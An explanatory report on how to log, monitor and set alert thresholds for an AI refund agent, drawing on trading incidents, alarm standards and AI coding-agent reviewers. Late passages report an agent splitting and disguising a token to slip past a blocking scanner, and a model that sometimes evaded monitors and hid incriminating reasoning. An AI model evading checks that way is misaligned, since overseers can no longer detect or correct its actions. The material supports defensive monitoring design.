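Sharif also suggests keeping two copies of the log, one for everyday searches and one that accepts only new entries, with different people in charge of each. Comparing the copies every hour or day would reveal lost or altered entries, but not a refund that never reached the recorder, because both copies would lack it.

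Numbers and heartbeats can't reveal a refund that bypassed the gateway, because the gateway can't number a request it never received. The shop can find such refunds only by comparing its log with the payment company's list, which is called reconciliation. A program that the agent can't control uses the payment company's transaction numbers to check that every refund on the list is in the gateway's log, and that every refund in the log is on the list. A refund missing from the log suggests a bypass or a lost record, and someone should investigate at once. A refund missing from the list is usually less urgent, because it may have failed or may still be on its way. The program should wait a few minutes before reporting either, or ordinary delays will cause false alarms.

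Trading firms do something similar with drop copies, which are feeds of executed trades that exchanges send to a firm's risk staff. Each feed comes from the exchange over a separate connection, so it still arrives if the trading program crashes or logs its trades wrongly. Risk staff can compare the feed with the firm's own records during the day to spot trades that those records are missing. But a drop copy covers only one exchange, so a firm that trades on ten has to combine ten feeds to know its total position. A feed limited to executed trades also leaves out orders still waiting in the market.

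The shop could build a modest equivalent. Many payment companies can send an automatic notice of each refund, and the shop could direct these notices to a machine that the agent can't reach. It could then reconcile refunds every few minutes instead of waiting for the monthly statement.

### When logging fails

The log's disk will eventually fill up or its network will fail, and the system must then either stop acting or act without a record. Control AU-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls requires an organisation to alert named staff when logging fails and to take further steps it has chosen in advance. NIST's examples include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and stopping the generation of new ones. A stricter, optional version calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless the organisation has another way to log.

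For systems like the refund agent, stopping is the better default. Sharif's rule on money supports this, because a gateway that must log its approval before each payment can't approve anything while the log is down. But anyone who can fill the disk can then halt the shop's refunds. To reduce this problem, the gateway could store up to ten entries locally during an outage, then refuse further refunds until it has delivered them. If it lost all ten, the shop would be missing records of at most €2,000 in payments, because each refund is limited to €200.

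A failure to publish fingerprints is less serious. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the agent carries on if the blockchain is unavailable, and the recorder keeps adding entries. A longer outage gives an intruder more of the log to rewrite, so the shop could tolerate perhaps an hour before stopping the agent. Someone outside the shop should also check that fingerprints arrive on time, because a dishonest operator could delay them deliberately.

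### Privacy

A log that records everything an agent reads soon contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. It also becomes a target for thieves, and more people usually have access to a log than to the customer database.

Sharif's answer is to log only fingerprints of the raw inputs and outputs. According to the draft, nobody can reverse a fingerprint, but this is true only if the content is hard to guess. There are 20,000 possible refunds from one cent to €200, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints in well under a second. Fingerprints also make a log less useful for monitoring, because an alert threshold on euros per hour needs the actual amounts. The shop could store the amount openly and protect the customer's message.

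Encryption keeps more of the information. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, while the sealed part of the log contains only fingerprints and basic details such as the time and the tool. The operator can then disclose selected entries by sharing only their keys. An auditor looking into three refunds out of a thousand receives three keys and can read those entries and check them against the seal, but can't open the rest.

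The protection depends on how the keys are related. A master secret produces a key for each batch, and each batch key produces the keys for the events in that batch. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch.

Deletion is also difficult because EU data protection law can require a company to erase a customer's data, while a hash chain exposes any removal. Destroying an event's key isn't enough if the batch key can regenerate it, so the company then has to destroy or replace the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys meets the legal standard for erasure.

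Sharif would instead replace the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the original fingerprint so that the chain still connects. But a dishonest employee could erase the record of an embarrassing refund and give privacy as the reason, and the chain would show only that an entry had once been there. The right to create tombstones should therefore belong to someone who doesn't run the agent.

### What EU law requires

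*Article 12* of the EU's 2024 AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

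*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

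These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

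A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, Article 12 doesn't require a separate recorder, a hash chain or an outside copy. A company could comply with a log that the AI system writes itself and an administrator can edit.

### Standards still in draft

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common requirements for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had just reached its final draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a companion meant to support the AI Act, *prEN 18229-1*, which is further behind. According to the standards distributor iTeh, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before providers face the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC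 have already published one standard to support the Act, but *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes it as covering quality management.

Sharif's format has a much weaker status. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. According to its front page, it should be cited only as work in progress.

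Its legal guidance also contains errors. It gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, although the postponement had appeared in the EU's Official Journal the month before. It also wrongly attributes the six-month rule to Article 12 and describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. A developer could borrow the draft's paired entries and gap records, but should take the legal requirements from the Act.

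## How alert thresholds are set in advance

During its trial period, the refund shop learned that the agent normally makes about one refund a minute. The shop now has to decide how many refunds, in how many minutes, should wake an employee at night.

### Why the limit comes first

People who notice something odd while they are busy often look for a harmless explanation and find one. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), the penalty decision of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, several fields on the screen showed the true value. The trader checked only a different field, where missing price data had produced the figure −58,000,000, and carried on because the digits looked right. When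 European share prices fell, the staff covering the monitoring that morning did not at first suspect an order from their own firm, and they phoned other desks and searched the newswires for a cause.

Agreeing on an alert threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure, because people who choose a threshold after a loss can fit it to the outcome. An owner who wants to look careful can pick a value that the fault exceeded, and a supplier who wants to avoid blame can pick one that the fault stayed below. Neither has to consider how often that threshold would have interrupted legitimate work.

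### What a threshold specifies

A number is of little use if nobody has to act on it. On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents that later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A complete threshold has six parts:

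| Part | Example for the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Refunds in the payment company's notices |
| Value | 15 or more |
| Time window | Five minutes |
| Recipient | The support employee on call, by phone |
| Required response | Pause refunds, then check the latest ones against the orders |
| Who may change it | The finance manager, in writing |

The planned response to an alert should say what happens if the employee handling it can't tell whether it is real. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now expects staff to pause the activity for its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The team that runs the agent should not be able to change the threshold alone, since the interruptions affect that team most.

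### Weighing a false alarm against a loss

Let *p* be the probability that there is a fault, given what the log shows. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss that an alert avoids if the fault is real. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the shop wastes *C* whenever there is no fault. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pL*. The alert is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

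*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a false alarm costs the shop €200 in overtime and delayed refunds, while a timely alert saves €3,000. The shop should then raise an alert whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 200 / 3,200, or 6.25%. Just above this threshold, about 15 in 16 alerts would be false, but raising them would still save money on average. If the employee could rule out a fault from a phone at a cost of €10, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%, so the shop could act on much weaker signs of a fault.

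### Counting refunds in windows

To apply the rule, the shop needs to know how often honest refunds bunch together by chance. If they arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number in a window follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of *m* refunds per window, the probability of exactly *k* is:

*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

A five-minute window contains five refunds on average. The probability of 15 or more is 0.000226, or about one window in 4,400. A day has 288 back-to-back windows, so a rule that alerts at 15 refunds gives a false alarm about every 15 days. During the slow fault, the average doubles to ten and the probability of reaching 15 rises to 8.3%. Detecting the fault then takes 12 windows on average, or 60 minutes.

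The same calculation works for a rule of seven refunds in one minute:

| Rule | False alarms | Slow fault found after | Fast fault found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in five minutes | One every 15 days | 60 minutes on average | Usually five minutes or less |
| 7 in one minute | One every 8 days | 220 minutes on average | One or two minutes |

The slow fault costs €50 a minute, and the five-minute rule takes an average of 60 minutes to detect it, so the average loss is about €3,000. With the one-minute rule, the average loss is €11,000, which exceeds the shop's €10,000 limit. The fast fault costs €1,000 a minute, so waiting for the end of a five-minute window could use up half the limit. The shop therefore runs both rules. Even so, about 3% of slow faults would last 200 minutes, and cost the full €10,000, without triggering the five-minute rule.

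Under the cost rule, 15 is a sensible threshold. Suppose a slow fault occurs once in 100 days and lasts an hour. It affects 12 of 28,800 five-minute windows, so the odds of a fault in any given window are about 1 to 2,400 before anyone looks at the count. A count of *k* is 2ᵏ*e*⁻⁵ times as likely during the slow fault as in normal operation. For 15 refunds this is about 221 times, which raises the probability of a fault to 8.4%. For 14 refunds the probability is only 4.4%. If the shop misses the fault in this window, it will lose another €3,000 on average before the next alert, so the limit is the 6.25% calculated above, and 15 is the lowest count at which the probability of a fault exceeds it.

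Real refunds probably cluster more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because one bad batch of kettles can lead to dozens of legitimate returns in a morning. The shop can check this in its trial data, since the variance of Poisson counts equals their average. If the variance is much larger, these formulas will underestimate the number of false alarms. The shop should then base its thresholds on the counts it has observed, perhaps with separate values for busy and quiet hours.

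### Why most alerts are false

Over 100 days the two rules together produce about 18 false alarms. If one real fault also triggers an alert in that time, an employee who answers an alert has roughly a 5% chance of finding a fault.

Each rule is almost always right about an honest window, but 100 days contain 172,800 windows, nearly all of them honest, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to computer intrusion detection in 2000. Because attacks are so rare among ordinary events, a detector's usefulness depends mainly on its false-alarm rate, even if it catches every attack.

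If the shop raised the threshold to 16 refunds in five minutes, it would get a false alarm about every 50 days instead of every 15, but would take 103 minutes on average to find the slow fault. At €200 each, the 18 false alarms for every real fault cost €3,600. That is a reasonable price if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed until the monthly statement.

### CUSUM

A fixed window discards its count when it ends. If the agent makes 14 refunds in one window and 14 in the next, neither triggers an alert, although two such windows in a row would be very unlikely in normal operation. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by carrying small deviations forward. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. If *x*ₜ is the count in period *t*, the running tally is:

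*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The system raises an alert when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the normal rate and the rate during a fault, so the tally tends to fall back to zero in normal operation and climb during a fault. For the shop, 1.5 a minute is a suitable allowance. If the tally starts at 0 and the next four minutes bring 2, 3, 1 and 2 refunds, it moves to 0.5, 2, 1.5 and then 2.

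The shop could also update the tally continuously, adding 1 for each refund and subtracting 1.5 for each minute that passes, but never letting it fall below zero. With a limit of 11.5, the shop gets a false alarm about every 15 days, the same as with the five-minute rule, but it finds the slow fault in about 20 minutes instead of 60, and the fast fault in about 40 seconds.

CUSUM is more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the normal rate. If legitimate refunds rose to 1.6 a minute during a sale, the tally would trigger a false alert after about an hour on average, whereas the five-minute rule would take nearly five hours. An employee may find "15 refunds in five minutes" easier to check than a tally of 11.6. The shop could use CUSUM for the slow fault and keep the one-minute rule as a simple backup for the fast one.

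### Burn rates

Online services have a similar problem, because a total failure needs a response within minutes while a small one can do as much damage over several weeks. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* deals with both by measuring how quickly a service uses up its allowance of errors. A service level objective (SLO) is a target such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, and the burn rate is the speed at which the service uses it:

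burn rate = error rate / (1 − target)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

To set a threshold, the service's owner decides what share of the budget a fault may use within a certain window before someone hears of it. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, documentation from a company that sells monitoring software, gives the conversion:

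threshold = (SLO period × share of budget used) / window

An alert for using 2% of a 30-day error budget in one hour has a burn-rate threshold of 720 hours × 0.02 / 1 hour, or 14.4. If the error rate stays constant, the alert fires after the window length multiplied by the threshold and divided by the actual burn rate. With a 99.9% success target, a total outage has a burn rate of 1,000, so this alert would fire after 60 × 14.4 / 1,000 minutes, or about 52 seconds.

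Google suggests these starting values:

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 1 day | 2 hours | 3 | Open a ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket |

An alert fires only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the loss is significant, and the short one shows that it is continuing. After an engineer fixes a fault, the one-hour average can stay high for most of an hour, but the five-minute average soon falls and ends the alert.

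Simpler rules work less well. A rule that raised an alert whenever errors exceeded 0.1% over ten minutes could send engineers 144 alerts a day while the service still met its target. Some teams instead require the error rate to stay high for a set time before alerting. Google advises against this because a brief recovery resets the timer. In its example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers a ten-minute rule, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget.

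Burn rates suit busy services better than quiet ones. Suppose the shop allows 0.1% of refunds to have no matching return in the warehouse records. The agent makes about 60 refunds an hour, so one mismatch in an hour is 1.7% of them. That is a burn rate of nearly 17, high enough for a single lost parcel label to trigger an alert that wakes someone. Google's remedies include pooling related services, generating artificial requests and accepting a looser target. If the shop allowed 1% instead, it would take nine mismatches in an hour to trigger the alert.

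### Requiring detectors to agree

The shop could use three detectors that draw on different records. One could count requests at the gateway, another could total the payment company's notices, and a third could look for refunds without a warehouse return. If each detector misses a fault with probability *m*, and they fail independently, a rule that needs any two of them to agree misses it with probability 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³. The same formula gives the false alarms, with *f*, the false-alarm probability of one detector, in place of *m*. If each detector misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest periods, the results are:

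| Alert when | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector triggers | 10% | 1% |
| Any of three triggers | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of three trigger | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three trigger | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults than a single detector, but only if the detectors fail for different reasons. If a shared cause prevents all three from detecting 5% of faults, the rule will miss at least that 5%. In the London outage of October 2026, both generator controllers read the same misleading voltage, so a vote between them would not have changed the outcome.

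In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage reconsiders only those, so an alarm requires both stages to agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52 real cases. Both stages read the same text, so their errors are probably related.

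Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often actions are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them but also block some 850 harmless actions. Using both stages would catch about eight and block only 40 harmless actions, so one alert in six would be real, compared with one in 90 for the first stage alone.

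The miss rate also depends on which dangerous actions the testers choose. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test in which the system missed 81% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. The test used ambiguous instructions for tasks such as deleting old code branches, and an AI model labelled the results with some human checking. It covered only 253 actions, many of which never reached the classifier. Despite these limits, the result is a good reason for owners to test a detector on their own system before using a published figure to set a threshold.

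### Alarm overload

The cost rule counts each false alarm separately, but frequent false alarms also make people less likely to respond to the next alarm. EEMUA 191, a British guide to industrial alarm systems, regards an average of up to one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for a plant operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses a similar average and defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. In 2014, the nursing researcher Barbara Drew and colleagues reported that about 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed in hospital intensive care were false.

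The refund shop's one false alarm every five or six days is well within these limits. But an employee who watched 100 such agents would get about 18 false alarms a day.

How a screen presents alerts matters as well as how many there are. Citigroup's trader received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which displayed 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode all the others with one click, without scrolling through them. The warning about the basket's total value might have stood out, but the missing price data left it without a figure. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that gave a total of about $196 billion.

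The next safeguard also relied on people reading alerts. Within six seconds, the trading system generated 284 notices of unusually large orders, but the desk covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate them. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed a query 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. It lost $48 million and paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

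The firm had already had trouble with alerts in May 2018, when its monitoring tool did not sort them by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. They saw the notice of a rejected sale only after the market's closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. A single alert stating the basket's total value would probably have helped the trader in 2022 more than 711 alerts about its parts.

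Approval requests from coding agents cause a similar problem. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, and testers may take less care in an artificial project than developers do in their own. The artificial setting is a less likely explanation for the decline during a session, because the testers all worked under the same conditions.

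*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the volume of alerts for a similar reviewer at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by its coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agents found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

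Trębacz and colleagues don't report precision, the share of denials that were justified, so any number of the seven denials could have been wrong. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved, but this doesn't show whether its denials were justified, since users often approve without reading.

In a different tool, which reviews code for mistakes, OpenAI deliberately accepted slightly more missed mistakes in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy check. If people ignore alerts, that can justify a higher threshold than the cost rule suggests, though it may be better to reduce the noise first.

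A preset limit can also return control to a person when an automatic check keeps blocking an agent. Anthropic sets this limit at three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

Fixed thresholds are limited because people can set them only for quantities they thought of measuring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an agent got a login token past a scanner that had blocked it. The agent split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the complete token never reached the scanner. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

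Hard limits on consequences cover part of this gap because they don't depend on how a fault arises. At the shop, the gateway could refuse further refunds once the hourly total reaches €6,000, twice the normal amount. This limit would apply whether the agent made too many refunds, made them too large or failed in a way nobody had considered. Citigroup's London desk had no such block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the whole order. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each share in a basket, but this was too high to be much use. The firm reduced it to $250 million three days after the error.

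A limit on totals misses faults that leave the totals normal, such as refunds for orders that never shipped. To catch these, the shop also needs a threshold on mismatches between refunds and warehouse records.

Thresholds also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised that limit to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new value until after the error in May 2022. At 5%, the control would have stopped more of the erroneous orders. A temporary change should therefore have an end date, after which the old value returns unless someone renews the new one. The shop should also review its thresholds at fixed intervals and whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change.

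A new model can make a detector less reliable even if the threshold stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in behaviour. But it also found that the new model was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to, so some of the drop in flags could be due to poorer detection. To test for this, an owner can plant known faults and check whether the detector still catches as many as before.

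Anomaly detection can supplement fixed thresholds. A program learns the usual pattern of refunds and reports departures from it, such as a sudden concentration of refunds in one postcode, without needing a rule about postcodes. It will also report many harmless changes, and it may miss a fault that grows slowly enough to become part of the usual pattern. The shop should probably add these reports to a list for an employee to check in the morning, and call someone at night only when a fixed threshold is crossed.

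OpenAI gives its own supplementary monitor more power, letting it review an agent's whole series of actions and pause the session until the user has looked at it. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. The company also turned the failures it had observed into new tests. Similarly, after an employee confirms a new kind of fault, the shop can add a threshold for it and run the new rule on old logs to count the false alarms it would have raised.

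## How fast detection and response must be

The refund shop can tolerate a loss of €10,000, and the fast fault costs it €1,000 a minute. The shop therefore has ten minutes from the first wrongful refund to the last. For the slow fault, at €50 a minute, it has 200. The general formula is:

time budget = tolerable loss / loss rate

This formula does not depend on the monitoring software. A team that starts from its tools might choose a five-minute target because its dashboard refreshes every five minutes. Another might buy alerts that arrive in milliseconds, although nobody will answer them for several minutes.

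### Dividing up the ten minutes

During the fast fault, the shop keeps losing money until the log records the extra refunds, the counting rule detects them, an employee decides what to do and the stop takes effect. By then the payment company will already be processing a few more refunds that can't be recalled. All of this must fit into the ten minutes.

| Step | One-minute windows | Five-minute windows |
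|---|---|---|
| Recording | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Detection, at worst | 80 seconds | 330 seconds |
| The employee's decision | 300 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Stopping the agent | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Refunds already under way | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 8 minutes | 12 minutes 10 seconds |
| Loss | €8,000 | about €12,200 |

The one-minute rule needs seven refunds in a window to trigger an alert. If the fault starts less than about 20 seconds before a window ends, it adds too few refunds to reach seven, and the alert doesn't fire until the end of the next full minute. The five-minute rule can miss the end of a window in the same way, but the next window ends five minutes later, and that delay is enough on its own to exceed the budget.

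The employee's decision takes more than half of the eight minutes. The shop would save €150 if the log recorded refunds in one second instead of ten, and €1,000 if the employee decided a minute sooner.

The time budget also depends on which fault the shop plans for. If the extra refunds were €200 each instead of €50, the shop would lose €4,000 a minute and the budget would be two and a half minutes. The other steps take three minutes in total, so the shop would exceed the budget even if the employee decided instantly. The gateway's hourly limit of €6,000 would slow the loss. If the limit applied to any 60-minute period, no fault that went through the gateway could cost €10,000 in less than about an hour.

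### Process safety time and the fault tolerant time interval

Engineers in chemical plants use the same idea under the name "process safety time". In IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, this is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it could cause if the safety system does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it much as the shop does:

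process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm value) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow give the example of a gas compressor that normally runs at 62°C, has an alarm at 80°C and must not exceed 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10 degrees a minute, the operator would have four minutes to respond after the alarm. Real temperatures rarely rise this evenly, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates by simulating the plant, closing one valve and watching how the temperature responded.

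Carmakers use the "fault tolerant time interval" from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines the interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Guidance from the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2024) requires a chip to check itself often enough to detect a fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

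The end of the interval is harder to determine than the beginning. Jones and colleagues observe that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but that judging when the hazard begins is subjective. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers would introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time they find. This makes the judgement more consistent but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the threshold, as with the shop's €10,000.

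Engineers also disagree about when to start counting. The definition in IEC 61511 starts at the failure, but Akintoye and Harrow's formula starts at the alarm. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) also counts from when the safety system triggers, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. At the shop, the two starting points can be 90 seconds apart, so an employee who thought the ten minutes began with the alert could let the loss reach €11,500.

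A common rule of thumb limits the response to half the process safety time. Dearden explains that a margin is needed because valves begin to stick and sensors get dirty as they age. The rule leaves room for the response to slow by about 7% a year for ten years. That would be more than a simple electrical switch needs and possibly too little for a valve in a dirty pipe. The shop's response takes 390 of the 510 seconds left after the alert, or 76%, so it exceeds the limit. The shop has no valves, but its response could also slow, for instance if a new employee doesn't know the procedure. The shop should at least measure its response time again whenever its staff or software changes.

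### Why the target covers slow cases

Safety engineers plan for the slowest response. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* adds up the guaranteed maximum time of each component. It quotes IEC 61784-3, a safety communications standard that allows measurements only as a plausibility check on this calculation. *Configuring the safety program*, part of a manual for Siemens controllers, also tells engineers to always assume the maximum.

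Nobody can guarantee a maximum response time for a person, but an owner can set a target for the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses finish, or for the 99th. An average would hide the slow responses that do the damage. If the employee on call decides in three minutes nine times out of ten but takes 23 minutes the tenth time, the average is five minutes, as the shop planned. But with the other steps, the tenth response takes 26 minutes and costs €26,000.

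The slow fault has the same problem. The five-minute rule usually detects it well within the 200-minute budget, but detection would take about 175 minutes at the 95th percentile and about 265 at the 99th, which exceeds the budget.

The right percentile depends on how often the fault occurs and how much harm an overrun would do. If the fast fault happens once a year, a 95th-percentile target allows an average of one overrun in 20 years, which a shop could probably accept but a chemical plant could not. The target should also cover the whole response. If each of the five steps has a 1% chance of running late, and the delays are unrelated, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will run late.

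Confirming a high percentile of response times takes many drills. If 59 drills in a row finish on time, the shop can be 95% confident that at least 95% of responses would too. To be equally confident about 99% of responses, it would need 299 on-time drills in a row.

*Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) suggests that 95% of an AI agent's dangerous actions should stop within two seconds of detection. Bouzoukas offers this number as an example and doesn't derive it from a loss. Two seconds of the refund agent's fast fault cost about €33, so the shop would gain little from stopping that fast, but two seconds could be far too long for a trading firm.

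### When a person is too slow

Akintoye and Harrow divide an operator's response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. If these four steps and the machine's own delays take longer than the time available, the stop must be automatic. The shop has ten minutes and its other steps take three, so an employee has at most seven to respond.

People can answer an alarm quickly if they are already at the screen. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports tests in which professional operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 20 seconds. These response times don't include waking up, finding a laptop and logging in.

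EEMUA 191, the British alarm guide, recommends designing safety alarms to give an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond, which is longer than most people need. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), from the safety consultancy exida, estimates a 90% chance of success even for a trained operator who is always watching, sees ample signs of trouble and has more than 20 minutes. This is a planning estimate and doesn't come from a particular experiment.

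The shop's five-minute limit is demanding for its employee. The employee's task is easier than a plant operator's in one respect, though. A plant operator often has to work out which of several valves to close, while the employee only has to pause refunds and can look for the cause afterwards. Five minutes seems reasonable for someone at a desk in the daytime, but optimistic for someone asleep.

In the three faults that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the process safety time was well below 20 minutes, and they concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection in any of them. An operator may also have time to respond to one fault but not to another that triggers the same alarm. *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard*, a chemical engineering conference paper, describes a vessel with a pressure alarm. The operator has time to respond if an outlet is blocked, but if someone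 has left a bypass open on the fuel gas line, the pressure exceeds the vessel's limit in under 60 seconds.

An owner who relies on a person to act must maintain everything that person needs to do so. In its guide to the 61511 standard, the IEC (2003) treats the alarm and the shutdown switch as parts of the safety function if an operator has to act. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, takes a similar view in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*. It applies the stricter requirements of IEC 61511 if an owner relies on an answered alarm to cut a risk by more than a factor of ten, which requires the operator to succeed more than 90% of the time.

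### Stopping when nobody answers

The shop can avoid stopping the agent at every alert without depending on an employee to respond. The alert can start a timer, and the gateway can pause refunds when the timer runs out unless an employee has allowed them to continue. With a five-minute timer, the whole response takes at most eight minutes, even if the employee sleeps through the call. In the earlier example with the 23-minute response, the timer would reduce the cost from €26,000 to €8,000.

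If tapping "received" on a phone cancelled the timer, an employee could tap it and fall asleep again, so only a decision to let refunds continue should cancel it. The budget must also determine the timer's length. The 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for its most severe alerts would cost the shop €30,000.

An automatic pause will sometimes be unnecessary. If nobody answers a false alarm at night, honest customers will wait until morning for their money. That is a minor problem for a shop, but an unnecessary stop in a factory can be expensive or even dangerous. The IEC's guide therefore asks owners to specify any target they have for how often false stops may occur. It also says that a process should normally restart only after an operator takes action, because otherwise it could restart by itself as soon as the reading returned to normal.

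If a fault moves too fast for a timer, the system can stop first and call someone afterwards. Bouzoukas would let some triggers block an agent automatically while others only alert an engineer on call. At the shop, seven refunds in a minute could start the timer, and 30 could stop the agent at once.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router, SMARS, sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

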